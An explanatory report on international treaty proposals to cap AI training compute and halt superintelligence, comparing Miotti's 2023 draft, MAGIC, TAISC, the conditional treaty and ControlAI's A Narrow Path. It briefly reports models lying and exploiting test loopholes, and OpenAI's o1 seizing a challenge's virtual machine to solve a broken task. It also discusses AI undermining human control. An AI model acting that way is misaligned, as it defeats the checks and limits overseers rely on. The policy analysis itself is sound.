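# Treaty proposals to cap AI compute and halt superintelligence

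## What a compute cap and a halt on superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, though several leading AI companies say they aim to. Since 2023, campaign groups and research nonprofits have drafted international treaties to prevent anyone from building it. The drafts rely heavily on limits to compute, the computation used to train or run an AI system. A compute cap would ban training any system with more than a fixed amount of compute. A halt would ban all further progress towards superintelligence, whatever the method.

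Much of the vocabulary comes from two of the drafts. Miotti (2023) wrote the earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, while at the AI company Conjecture. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, provides a full agreement text with commentary. Both are proposals by private citizens, and no government has taken up either one.

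### Why some researchers expect extinction

Developers create today's AI models through an automated training process rather than by writing their behaviour line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the weights with any certainty why the model gave a particular answer or how it would behave in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can give it a goal by editing them by hand. Developers try to stop their current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in tests, but they do not fully succeed. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that today's methods will not reliably produce alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what people intend.

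Poor alignment is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but proponents of a halt worry about the same fault in a system that outperforms people at planning, research and persuasion. If such a system's goals did not include human survival, it might kill people as a side effect of pursuing those goals, or to prevent humans from building a competitor. Humanity would be unable to recover and try again. Scher and colleagues also expect little warning, because once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the step from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones might take months or a few years.

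Experts disagree about whether losing control of AI could plausibly lead to human extinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) examine the risk in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. For a severe loss of control to occur, they write, an AI system must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts who find extinction implausible think either that AI systems will never acquire these capabilities or that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the likelihood is uncertain and the severity potentially extreme, and the evidence does not support a much more definite conclusion.

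Expert surveys estimate the risk but don't settle the disagreement about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel of AI experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. That death toll is far below extinction, and the estimates cover catastrophes caused by any AI, not only superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite a more relevant 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. All of these estimates are opinions, and there is no track record of past superintelligences to check them against.

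The case for a treaty does not depend on certainty that superintelligence would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk governments tolerate elsewhere, for example in the nuclear industry. A reader who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who trusts monitoring to work, can reasonably reject their conclusion, especially since they concede that a halt would forgo useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also point out that someone unworried about alignment might want a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful systems.

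### Why the drafts count compute

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs each second. An NVIDIA H100, a chip made for AI work, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and the drafters use it as the standard for comparing hardware. A cluster of "16 H100-equivalents" has the capacity of sixteen H100s, whatever chips it contains.

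Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the usual rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

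6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A single H100 working at 40% of its top speed would need about 500 years to do a training run of this size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which would finish the run in about eleven days at the same efficiency. Such a run would therefore be hard to do without a large, expensive and conspicuous collection of hardware.

The rule is a good approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the rule counts only the active parameters. Training compute can also be estimated independently by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the duration of training and the fraction of top speed achieved. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods over 23 estimates, the results differed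 by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size hardly matters when one threshold is ten times another, but it matters a good deal to a developer whose run lands just under a legal limit.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons why governments could control compute: inspectors can detect large collections of chips, suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, anyone can quantify what the chips do, and few firms make them. Algorithms, data and finished models have none of these advantages because anyone with a copy can share it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

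A compute cap would help only if what a model can do depends substantially on compute. Erben and colleagues show that, across 231 language models, those with larger training runs tended to be better at predicting the next token, the basic skill they are trained for. Over the past decade, the compute used in large runs grew by a factor of about a hundred million, while language models gained many new abilities.

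The link between training compute and capability is looser for particular skills. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a standard test of mathematical reasoning after additional training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Developers can also let a finished model do more computation before it answers, which improves results without adding to the training total. Because training methods keep getting more efficient, a limit fixed in FLOP allows more capable models every year. Defenders of compute as a proxy for capability claim only that it is the best one available before a model exists to test.

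### Five requests that are easy to confuse

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some legal duty applies. That duty can range from light to absolute, so two people who both support "a compute threshold" may want opposite things. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run from the example above helps show how the main proposals differ.

*Oversight above a threshold* lets developers train models of any size if they accept supervision. The European Union's AI Act works this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The example run is below that threshold, and a run ten times larger would still be legal.

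Under a *compute cap*, training a model with more than a set amount of compute is itself an offence. Miotti's draft and the draft by Scher and colleagues both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, so the example run would be illegal under either. Both also set a lower threshold and allow supervised training between it and the cap. Miotti calls the lower threshold the Danger Threshold and the cap the Moratorium Threshold.

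A *temporary pause* ends on a set date, after which developers may resume whether or not anyone has solved the problem that prompted it. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They want to allow for a much longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments would need years to address other problems, such as the concentration of power.

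*Pacing* means deliberately slowing AI development without forbidding its goal, so a supporter of pacing can want superintelligence and expect it to be built. The example run could still go ahead, but later or after a longer gap since the previous run. People also use the term for slowing the release of existing systems. Bengio and colleagues list slower deployment, which would give workers time to adapt, among proposed measures against labour-market disruption.

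A *permanent or indefinite ban* has no end date, but an indefinite ban can be lifted once certain conditions are met, whereas a permanent one cannot. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues suggest more technical conditions, including an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Miotti would let an international agency lift his moratorium if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely. All three proposals are indefinite bans, and they are also calls for a halt because they aim to stop further advance towards superintelligence.

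A compute cap is a means of achieving a halt on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement demands a halt but contains no FLOP figure, so a person can sign it and still think compute caps are a poor way to achieve one. A cap alone would not secure a halt for long, since better algorithms would let developers do more under the same limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restrictions on research, which they admit are controversial.

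### How a draft becomes a treaty

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. Anyone can draft one, and nonprofits have often helped governments do so, but only governments can make it binding.

Typically one government, or a small group, proposes an agreement to others. Interested states then negotiate, either directly or in a standing forum, and the final text may differ greatly from the proposal. Once they agree on the wording, their representatives sign it. A signature usually signals intent but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. To be bound, a state must usually ratify the treaty, giving its formal consent after a domestic procedure that often includes a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. Miotti's draft follows this pattern, with signature open to all states, then ratification,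 and a 60-day wait before entry into force.

Treaties can take years to negotiate even when the governments involved want an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before concluding START I, their 1991 treaty on reducing nuclear arsenals. MIRI therefore does not expect states to adopt its full draft at once, and it outlines a series of earlier steps. The United States and China would first make a joint commitment against, for example, AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits.

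Each of these routes needs a *state sponsor*, meaning a government that adopts the proposal as its own policy and puts it to other governments for negotiation. A government that privately favours a halt but proposes it to nobody is not a sponsor, and neither is one that hosts a discussion of the idea without endorsing it. A government does not become a sponsor because its lawmakers sign a statement, even if a hundred of them do, or because a member introduces a bill in the national parliament. Signing an international declaration about AI risk that contains no ban does not make a government a sponsor either. A small state could sponsor a proposal, though it could not make the United States or China accept it.

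Scher and colleagues take much of their draft agreement's design from two arms-control treaties. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, states that have nuclear weapons agree not to pass them on, and the other parties agree not to acquire them. They model their preamble and statement of purpose on the NPT, including its promise that members may share in the peaceful uses of the technology.

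The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and lets a member demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, on another member's territory. MIRI took the challenge inspections in its proposal from the convention, along with a procedure for settling disputes.

Scher and colleagues caution that an earlier treaty with the same mechanism shows that states will accept it, not that it would work on AI. The NPT has also remained in force despite several failures: India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after joining. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their account a treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

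## Two draft treaties built on compute thresholds, 2023 and 2025

Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the November 2023 draft as a text that a government could propose to others. Formally titled the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, it has fourteen short articles. In March 2025 three researchers proposed another design, the conditional AI safety treaty. Both designs use the amount of compute in a training run to decide which runs governments should worry about. The 2023 draft bans the largest runs, whereas the conditional treaty lets them continue under audit unless an official body finds the risk unacceptable.

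### The 2023 draft, article by article

Two of the definitions in Article I cause problems. "Advanced hardware" means chips that someone could use to build an AI system above the Danger Threshold, which the draft sets at 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would reach that threshold in about a month, so the term covers nearly any modern AI chip. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer, so they could argue that hardly any of it counts towards the limit.

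Article II sets out the main duties. Each member state must prohibit soldiers and civilians from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between the Danger Threshold and the cap must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and estimates of how likely a serious accident is. The thresholds impose no duties on systems below 10^21 FLOP, though Article XI leaves states free to regulate them.

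Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute is used to build them. The draft defines human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. It includes no test for identifying either one. In practice, officials would rely on the FLOP threshold, and the capability ban would be a fallback in case somebody built a dangerous system with less compute.

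The ban would apply to existing models, because it covers possession and use and the draft makes no exception for them. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about forty times as much compute as the cap allows. Meta has made its weights public, so anyone with a copy would be holding a prohibited system.

Miotti (2023) defends the cap of 10^24 FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT, in *Taking control*, a companion policy paper from October 2023. He argues that AI systems already matched or beat people in several demanding exams, that some leading developers expected human-level AI within a few years, and that better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute. These are reasons to set a low cap soon, but they don't favor 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Miotti treats the number as a starting point for later revision.

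Articles III and X provide for that revision. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. However, the draft has no voting rule for changing it, and Article VI makes a future international agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds. A state that wanted the cap to remain unchanged could exploit this ambiguity.

Each state would enforce the treaty on its own territory. Article IV requires it to maintain and test an emergency plan for stopping a training run just before or just after it crosses the cap, and for withdrawing a dangerous model from use. In *Taking control*, Miotti suggests drills every few months, including one in which officials and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The draft lists no penalties, and suspected violations go to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

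Article V requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, in enough detail for others to check that nobody is using them to exceed the cap. The draft gives no minimum size for a large concentration, which matters when a single chip can reach the Danger Threshold. Members promise only to negotiate a protocol for inspections by independent evaluators. The draft does not restrict the manufacture or sale of chips.

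Article VII covers benefit sharing in one sentence, which says states will work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The draft does not specify which benefits, or who would pay for them. Article VIII is more concrete, setting up a hotline between national leaders, a reporting channel for AI developers and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Only two states would have to ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, and neither has to be the United States or China. Any two governments could therefore bring a global compute cap into legal force without affecting any frontier developer. Miotti's plan in *Taking control* was more ambitious. A major country would first impose a national cap and then draft an international treaty on the same lines, which most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. No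 government imposed such a national cap.

### What came from nuclear and chemical arms control

Miotti and Wasil cite the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and comparing the texts shows most of what their draft borrows. The preamble adapts the NPT's warning about the devastation that nuclear war would bring "upon all mankind". Article VI repeats the NPT's formula for verifying that states keep their obligations. Article IX applies the NPT's promise to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race to an AI arms race. The draft also follows the NPT in holding reviews in Geneva, though NPT members review their treaty every five years and AI would need closer attention. The sentence on benefit sharing serves the same purpose as the NPT's articles on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

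Miotti and Wasil's ban binds every member equally and covers everything from development to use, including transfer and possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for chemical weapons, whereas the NPT separates states with nuclear weapons from states without them. The draft's duty to declare hardware resembles the convention's duty to declare weapons and the plants that make them. Its clause on settling disputes also follows the convention closely, but is even closer to one in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose title the draft echoes.

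The draft lacks some of the provisions that make the older treaties work. The Chemical Weapons Convention created its own inspectorate and needed 65 ratifications to enter into force, while Miotti and Wasil leave the agency and the inspections to later negotiations. Like both older treaties, the draft lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it lengthens the notice period from three months to six. A government that suspected a rival of cheating could still give notice and lawfully begin a prohibited training run six months later.

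### A laboratory exempt from the cap

*Taking control* exempts a single laboratory from its cap. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), run by its member states, would be the only place in the world where anyone could train a system above 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the fullest account of it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They want a monopoly because they think advanced systems could improve rapidly during training, and inspecting the finished model would then be too late.

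MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the largest of the time, such as GPT-4, and look for ways to build them that researchers could understand and keep within bounds. It would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The staff would work in separate compartments, on systems cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

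Members would share MAGIC's results. The first would probably be scientific and medical discoveries from narrow AI systems, and passing these discoveries on to another country costs almost nothing. If MAGIC later built general systems that it could control, members would also divide the economic gains. This would give countries with no hope of winning an AI race a reason to join.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single secretive laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups would. They also acknowledge that its discoveries could be dangerous if they leaked, since a method that gets the same performance from a smaller model might make the largest models much stronger. They do not try to show that governments would agree to their proposal.

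One early reader of the treaty text raised a more basic objection in an online comment, which criticised *Taking control* and noted that the treaty draft itself does not mention MAGIC. The reader argued that the case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, including an international laboratory. If training somewhat above the cap is safe, governments will want to do it for their own projects, and if nobody can be sure it is safe, MAGIC shouldn't do it either. The reader also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but would not accept being told that a more responsible group would build the dangerous thing on their behalf.

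The objection is strong, but it assumes that the danger depends only on the size of the training run. Hausenloy and colleagues think it also depends on how people conduct the run. A laboratory with no competitors can stop for two years if a result worries its researchers, which a company in a race probably can't do. This reply justifies an exemption for studying systems close to those that already exist. It is much weaker for systems well beyond them, because the plan then relies on MAGIC's researchers recognising danger before it is too late, which the cap assumes nobody can do.

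The treaty draft partly shares this problem. Its agency would research highly powerful AI systems and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence of safety, but Article II does not permit it to train anything above the cap. The agency would have to get that evidence from systems within the cap, or the members would have to grant it an exemption.

Tolga Bilge drafted the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) in 2023 as a blueprint. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), it would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody to develop them above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory's limit would therefore be 250 times higher than everyone else's. An international commission would oversee the arrangement. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls on governments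 to adopt a similar combination of compute thresholds that fall over time, a shared safety laboratory and a compliance commission. In 2024 Bilge and Miotti published a longer plan together.

### What the proposals agree on

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed the conditional AI safety treaty in *TIME* magazine in November 2024. The activist group PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses AI development globally. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, a repost of the article, says many people find that unpalatable because AGI may be a long way off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. To address this objection, a conditional treaty would put the arrangements for a pause in place now but use them only when the danger appears.

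To work out the details, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed eleven proposals published since 2023, including the treaty draft, *Taking control*, MAGIC and TAISC. Most use a training compute threshold to identify the models that need regulation, and this threshold would generally be revised as algorithms improve. Many also require developers to protect their models from theft, and make further work on a model depend on its test results.

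The proposed compute thresholds differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Regulation would begin at 10^21 FLOP under the 2023 draft and at 10^25 under PauseAI's proposal. Trager and colleagues, who propose certifying countries that meet international standards, would require developers to hold a licence above 10^24. Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their thresholds on "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk rather than FLOP, and leave others to define those levels.

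| Proposal | Restrictions begin | Only a joint laboratory may go above | Nobody may go above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft | 10^21 FLOP | no such laboratory | 10^24 FLOP |
| *Taking control* | a Danger Threshold below the cap | 10^24 FLOP | no absolute limit |
| TAISC | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | no such laboratory | no absolute limit |
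| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | no FLOP figure | "tolerable" risk | "unacceptable" risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

Most of these figures are lower than those in national or regional law. The EU's presumption starts at 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. A vetoed California bill used the same figure. Researchers disagree about which compute to count. Some would include only a model's main training run, while others would add later training and the compute used to run the finished model.

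The researchers disagree more deeply about who should bear the burden of proof. Miotti wants developers to give evidence that a model is safe before they train it, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor must give evidence that the reactor is safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, expects that in practice governments will have to prove that a model is dangerous. He therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs with AI assistance can make a biological weapon.

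Researchers also disagree about whether a treaty is the right instrument. Some prefer a framework convention, a broad agreement to which states add detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Others expect negotiation and ratification to take too long and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues opt for a treaty because the potential harm is severe and would cross borders.

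### Who could order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty has a compute threshold but does not specify the number. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold, and could add other measures if compute proved too crude. Scholefield and colleagues would make no exception for an international laboratory and would ideally cover military projects too. They think the treaty could be effective only with the United States and China as members, which the 2023 draft does not require.

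A developer above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. A safety institute or another public body would conduct the model audit at intervals during development, testing for dangerous abilities and trying to make the model misbehave. The testers would see at least some of the model's inner workings rather than only its answers. Accredited private firms could carry out the other two audits. A security audit would check whether the developer can protect its model from theft, and a governance audit would check whether it manages risk properly and its staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses.

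The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but the detailed recommendations divide that power between the institutes and the member states. An institute would determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. The member states would then have to make sure that the developer stops, which could mean a government acting against one of the most valuable companies in its economy.

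Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they call for a pause only when an institute determines that it does. The first standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the second puts it on the institute. A model that an institute has tested without reaching either conclusion would fail the first standard without triggering a pause under the second. This may well be the usual result, because the UK's institute has stated that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

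They leave "unacceptable" undefined as well. Institutes could ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of the US nuclear regulator's target of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that figure from decades of experience with valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control.

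Institutes may also be able to run their most thorough tests only on models from their own country. American officials would then judge American models, and other members would have to accept their verdict. China had no official safety institute in early 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. The recommendations do not cover what happens if one country's institute clears a model that another considers dangerous. A reader of Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which announced the proposal, doubted that the leading states would bind themselves, given how hard it has been to get large polluters to accept meaningful limits on carbon.

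### One training run under both treaties

The earlier example run, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, takes about eleven days on 16,384 H100s. Under the 2023 draft, the developer would have to cancel it, and no safeguard or licence could make it legal. If the run went ahead, it would pass the Danger Threshold in under three minutes and the cap after about 42 hours, so the government, following its emergency plan, would have less than two days to detect the run and shut it down.

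The developer could instead train a weaker model. Cutting the data from 15 trillion tokens to 2 trillion reduces the total to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the regulated band. (The later draft from MIRI also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.) The developer would then have to satisfy its national regulator. *Taking control* gives examples of suitable evidence, including a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people of its own accord, and proof that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. Miotti admits that AI experts do not yet know how to demonstrate safety this way. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse everyone, and the real cap would be 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the official one.

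Under the conditional treaty, the developer's duties depend on a compute threshold that the institutes have yet to choose. If they chose 10^25 FLOP, as the EU did, the run would fall below the threshold and need no audits. If they chose 10^24, the developer could train the full model if it passed the security and governance audits and gave the institute access during training. It would have to stop only if the institute found an unacceptable risk and the government acted on the finding. Because the run would last eleven days, the institute would need to schedule its tests before training began or require the developer to pause at agreed points and wait for the results.

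## ControlAI's A Narrow Path, 2024

A compute cap leaves some routes to superintelligence open, such as having AI models do the research that makes the next models better. In October 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded and directs, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to close those routes as well. Miotti wrote it with several colleagues, including Tolga Bilge, whose TAISC Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had been partly modeled on. The plan covers the laws each country would pass and the international institutions that would keep countries from abandoning them, but it is not a treaty text.

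*A Narrow Path* starts from the premise that superintelligence built with today's knowledge could cause human extinction, but its introduction supports this unevenly. One reader who commented on the announcement checked the introduction's factual claims and judged about half of them accurate. For example, the evidence for the claim that AI can rival humanity was a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought that claim was probably true anyway, and anyone who accepts the premise on other grounds can still judge the policies on their merits.

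### Three phases and a twenty-year target

In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately set up laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. Once those defences work, the main danger is that competition between states or companies will break them down, so Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions that can withstand rivalry and rogue developers. Phase 2, Flourishing, would begin only once rogue superintelligence is out of reach and the international system is stable. Scientists would then lay the foundations for "transformative AI under human control", meaning AI that could greatly speed up science and economic growth while remaining a tool.

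ControlAI's summary gives a number of years only for Phase 0, but much of the work of the other phases has to be done in those years too. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said governments would need the time to pass national rules, agree on global ones, build new institutions and develop the science. Governments would therefore have to start on Phase 1 before Phase 0 ends.

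Miotti calls the 20 years a "forcing function". A fixed number makes policymakers ask whether all the measures together would hold for that long, when they could otherwise approve any measure that seems to help a little. Twenty years is also longer than ControlAI's estimate that superintelligence might otherwise arrive in three to 15 years. The low end came partly from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the high end allowed for a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs. Miotti says people who know how slowly institutions get built tend to think 20 years is too short.

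What would happen after 20 years is less clear. Phase 2 aims at transformative AI rather than superintelligence, so the plan doesn't end with anyone building what it bans. Miotti agreed with his interviewer that, in principle, the ban should last until people have learned to understand and align superintelligence, with 20 years as a figure that governments could rally around.

### Closing the routes to superintelligence

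Phase 0 bans superintelligence outright. That ban would be hard to enforce because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and nobody knows how to measure it, so ControlAI adds four safety conditions, each meant to block a way of developing it.

The most disputed condition is *no AIs improving AIs*. If AI systems did AI research at machine speed, a limit that was safe for the original system would soon be useless. Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 giving considerable help in developing GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips would be allowed. An engineer who asks a language model for code and uses it to improve that model falls in between. Miotti would have companies adopt protocols against self-improvement and train their staff to avoid it, and would leave the hard cases to the courts.

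One reader thought this condition added little protection and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. An author of the plan replied that it applies only to "found systems", the plan's term for AI that developers train instead of writing by hand, so most software would be unaffected. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, as is nearly every other useful AI system today. The definition protects ordinary programmers but not AI companies. By Miotti's own account, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers in 2024, so the condition would have required them to change how they worked as soon as it took effect.

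The next condition is *no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment*. Restricting what a system can access achieves nothing if the system can remove the restrictions. Miotti cites a test that OpenAI reported for its o1 model in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a faulty computer security challenge that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine hosting the challenge, started a new copy of the environment and solved the problem there. It never left the server, and people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. Miotti therefore wants outside inspectors to decide such cases, with the burden of proof on the company. A developer that found this ability in a model would have to remove or contain the ability, or give up the model.

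His interviewer suggested that companies would do this anyway, since nobody wants a trading system that escapes its limits and breaks the law. Miotti answered that a system with more access is more useful, so companies have a short-term reason to grant that access.

Under *no unbounded AIs*, a developer would have to say before deployment what a system can and cannot do. This is easy for a model trained only on medical scans to detect cancer, and fairly easy for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It is much harder for general systems, because users keep discovering new abilities long after release. ControlAI would therefore require developers only to rule out particular dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, using a method of their choice. If a model had never seen any chemistry in training and could not work it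 out from other material, Miotti would accept that as proof that it cannot give advice on chemistry. He concedes that nobody has yet put reliable bounds on a general system, though he thinks it is possible in principle.

The last condition would *limit the general intelligence of AI systems* so that they cannot become superhuman across a wide range of tasks. This addresses the most direct route to superintelligence, training ever larger models, and ControlAI would enforce it mainly through licences.

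### Licences, remote workers and data centres

Each country would have a regulator, independent of its politicians, to license AI development according to how much compute a developer uses. The developer would also need a valid safety case to deploy a system. The regulator could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently or have individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

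Miotti concedes that compute thresholds miss gains from better algorithms and, as o1 had just shown, from extra computation before a model answers. The plan therefore includes a performance test. Officials would give an AI system the same tasks as human remote workers, and if it did better, it would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. Miotti chose this level because people can do AI research, so a machine that matches them at general work could presumably do it too, and much faster.

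The test leaves very little margin. Miotti says "we are in the danger territory" once AI becomes as generally capable as a human, yet a system fails the test only if it exceeds human workers, and by then it has already been built. In the same interview, he recommends finding the dangerous level and stopping well before it, as engineers do with bridges. He says nobody can draw that line until there is a proper science of intelligence, which is a task for Phase 2. Until then, the compute thresholds have to provide the margin.

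ControlAI would also limit the total computing capacity of each data centre. Miotti compares this to the way nuclear inspectors estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to build a bomb after deciding to break the rules. For example, the 16,384 H100s from the earlier example, running at 40% of their top speed, would need nearly five years to do a training run of 10^27 FLOP. To finish in six months, a developer would need about ten times as many chips at the site, and inspectors should notice them being brought in.

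A developer could instead split the run between many sites. A hundred data centres of that size could finish it in less than three weeks if they worked together perfectly. Miotti replies that data moves slowly between distant sites, which makes training across them inefficient. But even if the hundred sites wasted 90% of their capacity, they would finish in about six months, so the limit on each site works only if someone monitors all of them. Miotti agrees that monitoring and sanctions would be necessary. He hopes that chips themselves will eventually report how much compute a run has used and whether its developer holds a valid licence.

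In the meantime, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut down a run. One reader worried that a company would hesitate to use a kill switch that costs it money, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if officials used it needlessly. The reader later concluded that the built-in chip controls were probably meant to give the regulator this power, and that shutdown by the company was a stopgap.

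### A commission, a joint laboratory and the states outside

An International AI Safety Commission would monitor the world's stock of computing power and check that each country was enforcing the safety conditions. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Countries would also monitor one another. Miotti thinks this could begin with ordinary inspectors visiting data centres, and that governments need not wait for better technology.

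The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would do the research that is too risky for private companies. It resembles the MAGIC laboratory that Miotti helped to propose in 2023. Like MAGIC, it would give countries a reason to sign up, because those that do would receive the results once GUARD has proved them safe. One reader suggested that GUARD should sell shares and subscriptions like a company, which might win over the AI industry.

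The interviewer asked why Nigeria, for example, would join if it could grow faster by staying out. Miotti answered that superintelligence threatens Nigeria as much as anyone else, and that members would share in GUARD's discoveries. The interviewer pointed out that many of these discoveries would also have harmful uses. Miotti agreed. A tool that can design medicines may also be able to design pathogens, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments and keep others to itself. Nigeria would therefore have the least assurance of receiving the most powerful technology, which it would want most.

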